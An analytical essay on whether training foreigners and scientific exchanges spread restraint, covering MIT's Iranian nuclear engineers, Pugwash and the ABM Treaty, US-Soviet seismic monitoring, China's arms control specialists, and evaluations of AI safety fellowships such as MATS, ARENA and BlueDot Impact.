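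At least three graduates, about 11% of the 28 whom Stockman traced, spent their careers building Iran's nuclear programme, while nearly two-thirds worked in the United States. If all seven untraced graduates had also joined the programme, the total would have been ten of 35, or 29%. Most of the class therefore probably gave Iran little or nothing, but a programme needs only a few people in senior posts, and Azim reached a senior post.

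The only evidence of what Azim believed is a 1992 conversation in which Moghimi asked him whether Iran was developing a weapon. Moghimi recalled Azim saying that there were only power plants and that a weapon would be "suicide" for Iran. Even if he was being truthful, the "suicide" remark was a judgement about consequences, and it does not show that he thought building a bomb would be wrong or that he had learned to think so at MIT.

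It is also hard to say how much the programme added to Iran's abilities. Akbar Etemad, who prepared the Shah's first plans for nuclear power in 1973, had studied in Switzerland, according to RFE/RL. Ali-Akbar Salehi, who became Iran's representative to the IAEA, earned his MIT doctorate outside the special programme. After the revolution, the new government wrote to the special programme's students to say it no longer needed them. It changed its mind within a few years, and could then call on people whose training the Shah had paid for.

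The two sides also had a personal connection through MIT. In *Alumni Diplomacy*, Robin (2015) quotes a radio interview with Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, who had started teaching at MIT when Salehi was a student there. Moniz took Salehi MIT souvenirs during the 2015 talks that led Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme. This may have made the talks friendlier, but Iran also badly wanted relief from sanctions. The agreement did not bring a lasting settlement. Polskie Radio (2026) reports that the United States and Israel began joint strikes across Iran on 28 February 2026.

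### Does civil assistance lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argues that Iran fits a general pattern in which civil nuclear assistance, even if it consists only of training scientists, makes states more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them. Skilled people make a weapons programme cheaper, so a leader who feels threatened may be more tempted to start one. The argument resembles Savage and Caverley's claim that military training strengthens an army whatever values the course teaches.

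*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. It found that states were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received IAEA help with the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing. Most IAEA training was on other subjects. GAO counted 5,713 fellowships between 1958 and 1976, of which 65, or about 1%, were in reprocessing.

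Other researchers doubted that ordinary civil assistance led to weapons programmes. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published *Correspondence*, a reply to Fuhrmann, in the same journal as his article. In his book, Kroenig blames only sensitive assistance, such as exports of reprocessing technology. According to Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, a study by Philipp Bleek supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some of Bleek's models, countries that received civil assistance were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek suspected that he had left out an important variable.

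Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear power reactors are more likely to start weapons programmes. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. The last row of the table is calculated from his percentages.

| | Power reactor running or under construction | No power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (one country in one year) | 780 | 5,418 |
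| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes started | 4 | 11 |

Countries with reactors were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme as countries without them, but the gap could have arisen by chance (p = 0.10). Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. When Miller controlled for this, their odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times those of other countries, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine models, countries with nuclear energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons.

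The reactor group included only four weapons programmes, so Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect. One of the four, Iran's, began while work on the country's power reactors had stopped. Miller acknowledges that the data are thin, but argues that they are evidence against the large effect many analysts expected. Among countries that sought weapons, those with nuclear energy programmes were only slightly more likely to succeed (four of nine, against three of eight without).

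Miller's explanation is that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. They attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and most depend on imported fuel that suppliers can cut off. In declassified assessments, US intelligence underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors 15% of the time, compared with 52% for countries without them. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme and in 9% of the years when they did not. Governments choose which assessments to declassify, so the intelligence figures may be skewed.

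Miller's findings are less reassuring about training than about reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. A country that has only sent students abroad has no large plant for foreign intelligence agencies to monitor and no fuel supply that other countries could cut off. Miller suggests that political pressure restrains energy programmes much more than it does looser forms of cooperation. Fuhrmann could therefore be right about training even if Miller is right about reactors.

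### Which came first?

Fuhrmann's result could also reflect reverse causation, with the wish for weapons leading a state to seek training. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 10 of 100 countries already want a bomb, and eight of them send engineers abroad, as do 32 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, whether or not they have trained anyone, and none of the others do. Four of the 40 countries that sent engineers abroad (10%) would then start a programme, compared with one of the 60 that did not (about 2%), even though training had no effect.

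- Among the 40 countries that sent engineers, four start a programme (10%).
- Among the 60 that did not, one does (1.7%).

The countries that sent engineers are six times as likely to start a programme, although the training had no effect at all.

Miller reports that Sweden explicitly designed its early nuclear energy programme to help prepare for weapons. Of the ten countries that had nuclear energy and weapons programmes at the same time, five began building power reactors after they had started to pursue weapons: France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan.

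Miller tried to reduce the problem by comparing each country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next. This rules out cases where the weapons programme visibly came first, but a leader may want a bomb for many years before taking a step that researchers can date. In Iran's case, documents released by the National Security Archive (2009) show that the Ford and Carter administrations were concerned about the Shah's nuclear ambitions while MIT was training his engineers. If he did want the option of a bomb, that may be why he asked MIT to train them.

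Suppliers' choices could distort the comparison in the other direction. If suppliers had refused to help the countries most likely to want weapons, assistance would look safer than it was. They do not seem to have done this. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little sign that concern about proliferation explained who received help. Suppliers used assistance to strengthen politically important relationships.

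None of these studies can fully separate the effect of training from the reasons for it. Training seems very likely to add to a state's ability to build nuclear weapons, since a weapons programme needs skilled people. It is much less certain whether training also makes a state want them.

### Can foreign ties hold a weapons programme back?

Hymans argues that training abroad can make a bomb less likely, because a government needs its scientists' commitment as well as their skills. Scientists with international reputations have a lot to lose from years of secret work they cannot publish. Their profession, in his account, also regards weapons work as uninteresting and dishonourable. They are more willing to complain about how a programme is run and can more easily leave for a job abroad.

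Hymans tested the argument on Yugoslavia, which worked on nuclear weapons for at least 15 years. It received three research reactors and reprocessing technology from abroad, and 15 Yugoslavs attended Argonne's school in the early 1960s. If civil assistance reliably led to weapons, Yugoslavia should have been a strong candidate to build them. Hymans concludes that its scientists' foreign ties made them less loyal to the project and hastened its collapse.

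Sponsors of training hope for something close to Hymans's idea that scientists absorb their profession's dislike of weapons. But his other mechanisms don't depend on it, since a physicist may leave simply because a foreign laboratory pays better. He also limits the argument mainly to badly managed programmes in developing countries, and excludes very large countries such as India and China, which can withstand the loss of many scientists. Some people who leave also come back, such as Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and then took nuclear secrets home.

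The MIT graduates fit the argument about leaving quite well, because most of the class settled in the United States instead of Iran. But that also means the graduates who took most readily to American life may have been the least likely to influence Iran's programme. The revolution influenced their decision to stay in the United States more than anything MIT taught them did.

### Weighing the norm against the skill

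A host that hopes to spread restraint along with skill can set out the trade-off roughly like this:

chance of a new nuclear state = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

If training raises a country's chance of success from 20% to 30%, it must also cut the chance that the country tries by a third to leave the overall risk unchanged, for example from 15% to 10% (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.10 × 0.30). MIT could check with an exam whether its students understood reprocessing, but nobody measured whether the programme made Iran less likely to want a bomb. Even if it had changed the students' minds, they did not decide whether Iran would seek one, and the government that sent them lasted only four more years.

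When a host country assesses the weapons risk of training foreigners, it should count only the skills they could not have gained elsewhere. GAO found nuclear training in at least 23 other countries, so if the United States had refused to train foreign students, they might just have gone to another country, and the United States might have lost whatever influence it had. Much of the training also had a clear safety benefit. Four American reactor suppliers trained 1,522 foreigners between 1970 and 1977, mainly to operate and maintain power plants safely. Without that training, their countries would have had less competent operators.

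Hosts can reduce the risk and keep these benefits by choosing carefully what they teach. In 1976, MIT, the University of California at Berkeley and the Los Alamos laboratory turned down a South African request for training in enriching uranium with lasers. The following year, the IAEA restricted fellowships in sensitive subjects to people whose governments accepted international safeguards on the facilities that would benefit.

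Hosts can also keep some control over what happens after trainees go home. The director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research had trained at Argonne, but Taiwan still pursued nuclear weapons. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about Taiwan's nuclear programme. According to an account cited by Miller, most said Taiwan had to accept the demands because it would soon depend on nuclear power for half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

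## Scientists who carried arms control ideas across borders

Most of the foreigners who studied nuclear engineering in the United States had no say in whether their governments sought a bomb. Some of the American and Soviet scientists who met to discuss arms control during the Cold War already advised their leaders. Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the idea, defines it as a network of recognised experts who share four things:

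- values that give them a reason to act, such as a duty to reduce the danger of nuclear war
- beliefs about cause and effect, such as the belief that missile defences speed up an arms race
- standards for judging what counts as good evidence
- a common policy project, such as a treaty

Haas argued that governments turn to experts when they face technical problems whose consequences they cannot predict. The experts' advice can change what a government thinks its interests are, and if members of the same expert community advise several governments, those governments' policies may converge. He accepted that the distribution of power between states limits how much influence the experts have.

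Members of an epistemic community, unlike trainees, argue as equals, so ideas can pass in both directions. They also keep meeting, so a member who slips back into the views of colleagues at home will have to defend those views abroad. They already advise their own governments, whereas a trainee may need decades to reach an advisory post. But selection effects may be even stronger than in a training course, because a government can stop sending scientists whose views it dislikes.

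### The case against missile defence

The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and from non-aligned countries. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests the claim that these meetings helped produce the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The claim comes mainly from political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*.

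In the 1960s, both superpowers were developing missiles that could shoot down other missiles, and the Soviet Union had begun to build a defence around Moscow. Some American scientists thought such defences would make both countries less safe.

The first was the arms race. Suppose, with invented figures, that country A wants 100 warheads to get through if it has to retaliate. Country B builds a defence that might stop between 10% and 60% of them. A's planners assume the worst case, 60%, and make sure they can launch 250 (250 × 0.4 = 100). If the defence stops only 10%, 225 warheads will reach B, more than twice the 100 that would have reached it had it built no defence.

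The other reason was the temptation to strike first in a crisis. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 150. If B waits for A to attack, 850 warheads get through. If B attacks first and destroys 850 of A's warheads, it can intercept the remaining 150.

These ideas took shape in the United States before they reached Moscow. Haas lists Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control among those showing that experts framed an issue before governments negotiated over it. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) describes a Harvard–MIT seminar, held around 1960, where American experts worked on arms control. Its members included the chemist Paul Doty, the engineer Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then an academic. All three later met Soviet scientists in Moscow, where Doty and Wiesner argued against missile defence.

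### Who persuaded whom?

Rani found strong evidence that American scientists changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence in January 1964, but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who knew him before and after the meetings thought they had changed his view.

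A record of a private meeting almost four years later makes this story less clear. A small group that had grown out of Pugwash met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. According to the American notes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the Soviet chairman, Mikhail Millionshchikov, recalled hearing the American scientist Jack Ruina call in 1964 for a ban on missile defences. Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and led its Pugwash group. He said the Soviet side had rejected the idea without thinking it worth analysing, because memories of the destruction in the Second World War were too vivid for anyone to propose giving up defences alone.

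Millionshchikov was pleased to see "a certain shift" in the Americans' views. They were now willing to discuss limits on offensive and defensive weapons together, as Soviet officials had long proposed. Another Soviet participant, Vladimir Khvostov, also found this very different from what he had heard at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Wiesner agreed that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defences.

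The other Soviet scientists did not sound like converts either:

- Anatoly Blagonravov doubted that defences drove improvements in the quality of offensive missiles, but conceded that they could affect the number.
- Alexander Shchukin said it was right and moral to improve defences at every level of armament. He later compared a limited defence to a cobweb that would stop nothing.
- Lev Artsimovich said the Soviets did not distinguish between "thin" defences, which could stop only a small attack, and "thick" ones.

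By Haas's criteria, the two groups were not yet a single epistemic community. They shared an aim and could argue about the same technical questions, but they disagreed about whether defences caused the arms race.

Still, the Soviet side had itself put ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin" on the agenda, so it was far from refusing to analyse the subject. The participants may also have been more sympathetic than they sounded. Rani reports that Soviet government officials attended the meeting, so in Kelman's terms people in authority could see the answers, and a scientist who had privately changed his mind might not have wanted to say so in front of them.

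After President Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defences in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an arms control group. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the committee gave American physicists much of the credit for persuading leading Soviet colleagues, in the late 1960s, that missile defences would fail and would speed up the arms race. The committee wanted to know whether the Americans still opposed missile defence, so it had a reason to be generous. But a change of mind in the late 1960s fits the Moscow record better than one in 1964.

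Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* argues that in Pugwash the West influenced the East more than the reverse. That is probably true of the theory behind the 1972 ABM Treaty, but the Americans had also changed their position. The two governments signed the treaty together with an agreement on offensive weapons, as Soviet participants had wanted.

### From the scientists to the treaty

The ABM Treaty allowed each country only two sites for missile defences, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 change cut the limit to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

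Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government to limit defences. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the scientists changed their own views. Rani found that Soviet participants had personal and institutional links to the top leaders, and that a public disagreement in 1967 between a Soviet scientist and a military official from the same country caught those leaders' attention. But there is very little evidence that any scientist appealed directly to a leader. Soviet policymaking was so secretive that such appeals could easily have left no trace.

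Millionshchikov's own assessments changed greatly between 1967 and 1972. At the end of 1967 he told the Americans that it was too early to take their questions to his government. If he recommended them to a leader, he would be "examined as if he were a student", and he did not want to be unable to answer. At the same meeting, his colleague Alexander Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Yet in September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences which, according to Evangelista, credited Pugwash with proposals that led to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Much had happened in those five years, but Millionshchikov also had an obvious reason to claim success for his own movement.

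Soviet leaders could have learned the argument against missile defence without Pugwash, because American officials were making it too. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 16 January 1964, the head of the US arms control agency told Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could give up large missile defences, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. That month, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was still sceptical. In June 1967, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara made the case in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

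Rani replies that Soviet scientists had reason to trust Americans they had known for years more than their leaders trusted American officials. An argument that limits would serve Soviet interests is more convincing from a Soviet adviser than from McNamara. This seems right, but the scientific and official channels were not completely separate. Doty told the Moscow meeting that his group's views were close to those of the US administration and that it had good contacts in government. Soviet officials may therefore have listened because they thought the scientists could tell them what Washington would accept. Von Hippel writes that the discussions sometimes served as an informal "backchannel" between the governments. If so, the scientists could have helped produce a treaty by carrying messages, even if no Soviet leader accepted their theory.

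The American scientists were more than spokesmen for their government, however. Wiesner and Ruina had advised it against missile defence, and Wiesner had publicly attacked its decision to build a system.

Soviet leaders may also have wanted a treaty for other reasons. Evangelista lists wider influences that include the rough equality of the two nuclear arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War. The treaty also appealed to people with different aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve several purposes at once, including disarmament and stability.

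Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. One is that Soviet leaders had already concluded that missile defences would not work, so they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty and got the agreement they wanted. The other is that they still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings were crucial in persuading them to limit it. On those odds, the chance that the scientists made the difference is at most about half. It could well be lower, because in the second case American officials might have persuaded Soviet leaders anyway.

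Soviet officials began to use the American argument, both in public and in talks. They may have believed it, or they may have learned which words would reassure the Americans. The same uncertainty affects most evidence that a norm has spread between governments. Even if the language was insincere, it had some value, because each side had told the other that it accepted nuclear deterrence and saw missile defences as a potential danger, which made later negotiations easier.

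Even if Pugwash did make the difference, it was an unusually promising case, with eminent scientists, well-connected Soviet participants and few other channels of communication. Rani chose it because it might have been a major success, so it cannot show how often such meetings succeed. The wider literature is little help on that question. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities has focused on scientists and on single cases.

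### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists' influence is easier to trace in the 1980s, when American seismologists set up instruments around a Soviet nuclear test site. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a first-hand account. All three writers took part in arms control work at the time, so they have an interest in its reputation, but they also report facts that count against the claim that scientists simply changed a government's mind.

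The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a complete ban. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make an explosion look 300 times weaker to distant instruments by setting it off in a huge cavern. Soviet officials feared American demands for inspections on their territory. Seismometers that record higher-frequency vibrations could help verify a ban because they make it easier to tell small explosions from earthquakes. In 1979, for example, a seismometer array in Norway picked up a test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan.

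The main events were as follows:

1. In December 1984, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power the following March.
2. On 6 August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to follow. Reagan did not.
3. About two months later, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said.
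4. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around test sites in both countries. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and then signed an agreement.
5. On 9 July 1986, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

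Gorbachev had therefore stopped testing before anyone proposed the stations. He also had a diplomatic reason to welcome them, since they could put pressure on Reagan to stop as well. Velikhov did ask permission, despite what he had said, so the government could have blocked the project. The Americans also needed their government's permission to ship the instruments and use federal land in Nevada.

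Gorbachev's wish for a test ban does not fully explain why he let foreigners monitor a nuclear test site, since he could have made speeches or invited journalists instead. The proposal for the monitoring stations came from scientists, one of whom could get an answer from the Soviet government within days. The stations quite likely would not have existed without these scientists, even though they had not persuaded Gorbachev to want a test ban.

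The project also influenced American politics. In August 1986, the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop US tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters took another six years to win over the Senate and get a moratorium into law. The stations probably helped them answer the objection that nobody could verify a ban, but the collapse of the Soviet Union before 1992 must also have made a ban easier to accept.

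Velikhov later showed Americans other secret sites. In 1987 he took members of Congress and scientists to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. Two years later, the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear down the radar. This seems to reflect a growing norm of openness among Soviet officials, but openness was also Gorbachev's declared policy, so officials had career reasons to follow it whether or not they agreed.

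Soviet scientists also advised their government on Reagan's space-based defences. Roald Sagdeev led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argued in Moscow that American support for missile defence would disappear if both countries cut their offensive weapons. In 1987 FAS told its members that Soviet negotiators had adopted this approach. The timing fits, but the claim comes from the organisation that gave the advice, and the Soviet leadership's own technical reviews had already found serious weaknesses in such defences.

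Access to leaders seems to have mattered more than freedom to speak. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that supporters of disarmament had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence in the 1980s. After the Soviet political system opened up in 1989, they could promote their ideas more freely but were less effective at getting them implemented. In a centralised state, a scientist trusted by the leader could bypass opponents, whereas American scientists had always had to compete with other groups for the government's attention.

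Because Velikhov's influence depended on Gorbachev, it could have ended if Gorbachev had fallen from power or lost interest in arms control. A returning engineer may similarly lose her protection when a sympathetic plant manager leaves.

### China's new arms control specialists

China had few arms control specialists when it joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980. In *Social States*, Johnston asks whether Chinese diplomats and experts adopted new norms by working in such bodies, or only learned to pursue old interests more skilfully. He treats much of the early learning as mimicking. The newcomers had to write papers and follow technical debates, so they copied the forum's routines, and China built up a group of specialists to do the work.

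One of Johnston's main tests is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996, less than two months after its last nuclear test. He thinks social influence explains the decision better than rewards or threats from other states, meaning that Chinese leaders wanted other countries' approval and did not want to be seen blocking a popular treaty. China received no large reward for signing. He also doubts that China gave up too little for the decision to need special explanation, since a ban would make it harder to improve an arsenal that was much smaller and less advanced than those of the United States and Russia.

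Johnston finds more evidence of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. Chinese officials were wary of the forum at first, but some who worked with it came to argue for this kind of cooperation at home. They might only have learned to say what neighbouring governments liked to hear, so Johnston examines whether China's conduct in the forum changed along with its language, and how officials explained the change in interviews.

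This is a better test than counting treaties, because it compares several explanations for the same behaviour. It still depends partly on what Chinese officials and specialists chose to tell an American academic. People who have built careers in arms control also have a personal interest in more of it, so persuasion may not be the only reason they support it.

If China signed the test ban mainly for approval, its restraint might depend on whether other countries are watching. Von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with the ban since 1998, even though the treaty has not entered into force. Both Trump administrations have accused China of carrying out small tests, but the seismic evidence is ambiguous. Even perfect compliance would not prove that Chinese officials had internalised the norm, because a test large enough for foreign seismometers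 to detect would damage China's reputation.

Weapons scientists had more direct contact. In the mid-1990s, the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They worked on arms control verification and on ways to guard and track nuclear materials to help prevent theft. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated some of these methods together in Beijing. The exchanges then broke down in a political dispute, when a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied.

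The exchanges had the same advantages as the Twinning projects in Morocco, because experienced professionals worked together on a practical problem, partly at the learners' own institutions. They also show how easily governments can end such contacts. The American and Soviet scientists kept meeting during the Vietnam War, and spent a whole session on it in Moscow in 1967, but they were mostly academics discussing policy. Weapons laboratories hold secrets, so a suspicion of spying was enough to make further visits politically very difficult. A few years of joint work could have taught Chinese staff how to track plutonium, but outsiders had no easy way to check whether their laboratories kept doing so.

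Evangelista doubts that we can learn much about China from the Soviet experience. Chinese and American scientists have far more contact than Soviet and American scientists did, so a meeting about arms control is less special. He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could act on scientists' advice if other parts of the security establishment objected.

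## AI safety fellowships and courses

The scientists who met through Pugwash were already eminent, and several advised their governments. People who join AI safety programmes are mostly starting out or changing career, and they hope to find work preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders have put at least $70 million into these programmes, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), which audited 17 of them. None of the 17 had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part.

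### What participants do

In a mentored fellowship, each participant carries out a research project under an experienced researcher. MATS, a non-profit that runs one of the largest, draws its mentors from research groups and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. To choose fellows for summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and automated scoring to cut the rest to about 600. Mentors then ranked the people who had applied to work with them (MATS, 2026).

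A smaller fellowship ended in Cape Town in April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes its projects, which included a test of whether AI agents can tell when to share private information with one another.

Taught courses give everyone the same material. At ARENA, in London, participants program in pairs for up to five weeks. They build neural networks, examine the inner workings of language models, train systems that learn by trial and error, and write tests for dangerous behaviour, then spend the last week on a project. BlueDot Impact teaches mostly online, through reading and group discussion. ML4Good and similar short camps are for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

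| Programme | Length | Selection | Cost or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants (summer 2026) | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel |
| Cape Town fellowship | 3 months | 10 fellows, about 1 in 100 applicants | About $20,500 per fellow |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 27 starters from 571 applicants (summer 2026) | Accommodation in London |
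| BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours | 342 offers to 450 applicants (2022) | About £440 per student (2022) |
| ML4Good | 9 days | People based in or near the region of the camp | Grant of £709,496 over two years |

The Cape Town cost comes from Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to donors. The ML4Good grant comes from Good Ventures, a foundation.

The share of participants from outside the United States and Britain is hard to find. ARENA's latest report lists Canada, India, Argentina and the European Union among participants' origins but does not give the number from each. The ten Cape Town fellows came from eight countries, including the United States but not Britain, so at least seven fellows came from outside those two countries.

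### What the surveys and career records show

MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2024 and reports that 78% of the 72 who answered were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend. The response rate was 46%, so about 56 of roughly 157 alumni are known to have been working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but 78% may be too high because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

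A second survey in 2025 drew 123 responses. MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and gives no response rate. About 64% of the 106 respondents it analysed by cohort had published something since the programme. The employer figures are much less useful. At least half of every cohort was counted as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI) and at least 83% at an AI safety organisation, so the two categories must overlap a great deal.

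The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75. This suggests that a fellowship works partly as a credential, like a prestigious foreign course that helps an officer win promotion.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, uses 647 online profiles of alumni from nine fellowships rather than surveying them. Of these alumni, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship and 11.1% had done one afterwards, so a first fellowship does not always lead straight to a job. This method avoids the problem of unanswered surveys but misses anyone who does not list the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and he calls those results directional.

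ARENA gets high response rates because it surveys everyone on site. All 26 people who finished the course in June 2026 answered surveys before and after it. Their average rating of their own skill at testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7. Among the 29 participants in the course that ended in February, confidence rose only from 8.3 to 8.7, perhaps because they started out more confident. Six of the June graduates had full-time AI safety jobs waiting for them, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

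BlueDot Impact's most informative evaluation, *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, reports that 18 of the 342 students worked on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 did about two years later. The figures came from a survey and a search of each person's online presence. BlueDot then checked the 105 newcomers' applications and found that 85 had already wanted to work in the field. It credited the course with changing the careers of the other 20.

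The course cost about £150,000 in total (342 × £440), which is £1,430 for each of the 105 newcomers but £7,500 for each of the 20. Even 20 may be too high, since ChatGPT came out that November and drew many people's attention to AI. But the course may also have helped some of the other 85 carry out plans they would otherwise have dropped. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role and no explanation of how BlueDot reached the figure.

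Two programmes in South Africa have published less about careers. Condor Camp ran a camp there for 24 people in November 2024 and reported the results on Manifund, a funding website. It recorded a 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety, which is about three people. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to eight, while the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. Eight participants applied for entry-level positions and two reached the later stages. Only 18 of the 24 seem to have answered one of the closing questions. The foundation's announcement about the Cape Town fellowship reports research posters and a closing event with more than 80 guests, but it appeared less than two months after the fellowship ended, too early to show much about careers.

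ML4Good published an impact assessment in response to the audit. It wrote in the audit's comments that the assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an attempt to estimate results for people who did not reply. The assessment has no comparison group either.

### Careers and conduct

None of these evaluations measured whether graduates follow a safety norm at work. Engineers at AI companies can face a choice fairly similar to whether to stop the line. Suppose a safety test gives a result nobody can explain the day before a new model is due for release. An engineer could ask for a delay, at the risk of annoying colleagues who have worked towards the date for months, or she could note the result and let the release go ahead. Evaluators could not tell which she did from a survey that asks where she works and how many papers she has published.

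A course can teach her to run the test. ARENA's weekly topics are mostly technical, and it acknowledges that the skills it teaches also apply to general AI development, so it selects people partly for their likelihood of going into safety. Nuclear training had a similar problem, because the host had to rely on graduates to use a skill as intended. Three MATS alumni described their current work as AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful, and two of them were helping to train new models at Anthropic. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

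These people could be the best placed to bring a safety norm to the teams that decide when a model is ready, even if sponsors regard them as failures. Whether they spread the norm depends on what they do there, which nobody has reported.

Fellows also learn from how their mentors work, just as Tunisian officers seem to have learned from American soldiers who voted. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. This was a pilot study that Navaie coded alone, and with only ten papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. If the pattern holds, fellows will probably learn to be frank about weaknesses in their work, but not to expect others to test it.

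### Who gets in and where they go

Most of these programmes choose people who already share their concerns. ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people who know something about AI safety. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how the programme asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ordering. Mentors later ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Most of the difference arose in the selection stages before mentors saw the applications.

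Selecting this way makes sense because mentors have limited time and people who understand the problem are likely to do better research on it. But it makes graduates' beliefs very weak evidence of the programme's influence. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field.

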